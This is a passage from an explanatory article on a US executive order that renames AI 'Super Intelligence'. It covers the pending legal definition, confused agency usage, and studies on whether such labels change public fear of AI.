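On the day Trump signed the order, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed a voluntary accord "on Super Intelligence". The companies promised to monitor their most advanced models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, to make sure the models do not break into other systems, and to let outside auditors check the controls. These promises don't depend on how "Super Intelligence" is defined, and they apply whether or not a model is as clever as a person.

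### A definition due in November

The old definition was supposed to be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the abilities the order describes. Kratsios also had to say whether this new definition should replace the one for AI in existing law, and which other laws would need to change.

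The 60 days ended on 28 November. No draft seems to have become public by early December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since he had to send the proposal to the president and the order does not require anyone to publish it. A week after the deadline, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still defined the new term with the old definition of AI.

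A new definition of AI could have wide effects if Congress adopted it, because many rules on federal contracts, grants and reporting rely on the present one, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains. If the new definition covered only systems able to do more than imitate human intelligence, a crude program that ranks job applicants might fall outside rules that now apply to it, though it could treat people just as unfairly as before. People who worry mainly about unintelligent systems in use today would have good reason to oppose such a change. According to Mondaq, the definition is more likely to expand. The old systems would then stay covered, and the term would still not indicate how capable a machine was.

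The order would not turn the Sanders–Casar bill into a ban on all AI, because a statute can define a term for its own purposes and the order is subject to other laws. But if the bill passed, officials would have to promote "Super Intelligence" while a new department destroyed "Artificial Superintelligence". Only the word "artificial", which officials are supposed to avoid, would distinguish the two names.

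Agencies have so far mixed the old term, "AI", with the new one, "Super Intelligence". Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a project to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls the project the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names, including Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

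Others have refused to change. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from the same state, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for leading language models that are superintelligent in the older sense or "close to" it. Lieu was trying to preserve the older meaning, but "close to" blurs it again, because a model close to superintelligence might equal people without surpassing them.

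Trump was still defending the name on 4 December. He said AI was not artificial but super, then added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that this called for a little care. He used the word both as praise for a product and as a reason to worry about it.

### Whether a label changes the fear

If people react to names, calling every AI system "super" could make them more afraid of ordinary programs or less afraid of machines that truly surpass us. Someone who has heard for years that such machines might kill everyone may be alarmed to learn that the tax office uses Super Intelligence. But after a year of using Super Intelligence for routine tasks such as renewing a passport, the same person may find it hard to see why anyone would want to ban it.

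Names can affect how people judge a machine. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies, with 397 and 622 people, that varied only the term for a decision-making system. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. However, all the terms were fairly neutral about ability, and none described the system as equal to a human or better.

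Changing the wording of a longer text seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of published articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. For each topic, half of the readers got a version with humanlike language and half got one without it. For example, some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

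The humanlike wording had little or no effect. Hou and colleagues asked who is to blame when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two rival explanations fit the data, and the data favoured no effect or a small one. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is too small.

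A fifth group of 97 people read articles that warned openly of catastrophe, including a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially, and they began to describe AI in more humanlike terms. So one reading session can change people's minds, but the humanlike wording was too weak to do it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alarming words, because the warnings also contained arguments and claims that the neutral articles lacked.

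These readers were also unusually attentive. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 of the original 900. A change of name could have more effect than this experiment suggests on people who see only a headline, because they have the label but little of the article's substance to go on.

Critics such as Goldberg and Winfield also worry that talk of superior machines distracts people from the harm that ordinary ones do now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in all, participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. At least in the short run, the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present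 harms, which concerned them more in any case. The experiments did not measure lawmakers' time, which may be more limited than public worry.

None of these experiments described the same machine as "human-level" to one group and "superintelligent" to another, so we can't tell from them whether Sanders and Casar's change of verb would affect how much people fear a machine. Even Hou and colleagues combined the two levels when they asked whether AI will be "as good as or better than" human doctors in 10 to 20 years, much as the first summary of the bill did with "match or exceed".

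The executive order makes one part of the question easier to study, because "AI" and "Super Intelligence" now officially refer to the same systems. A researcher could truthfully use either name for a program that checks benefit claims and ask people how much they trust it. But participants would read the name once, whereas the government is putting it on every new website, letter and report. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that language changes people's views gradually, through repetition.
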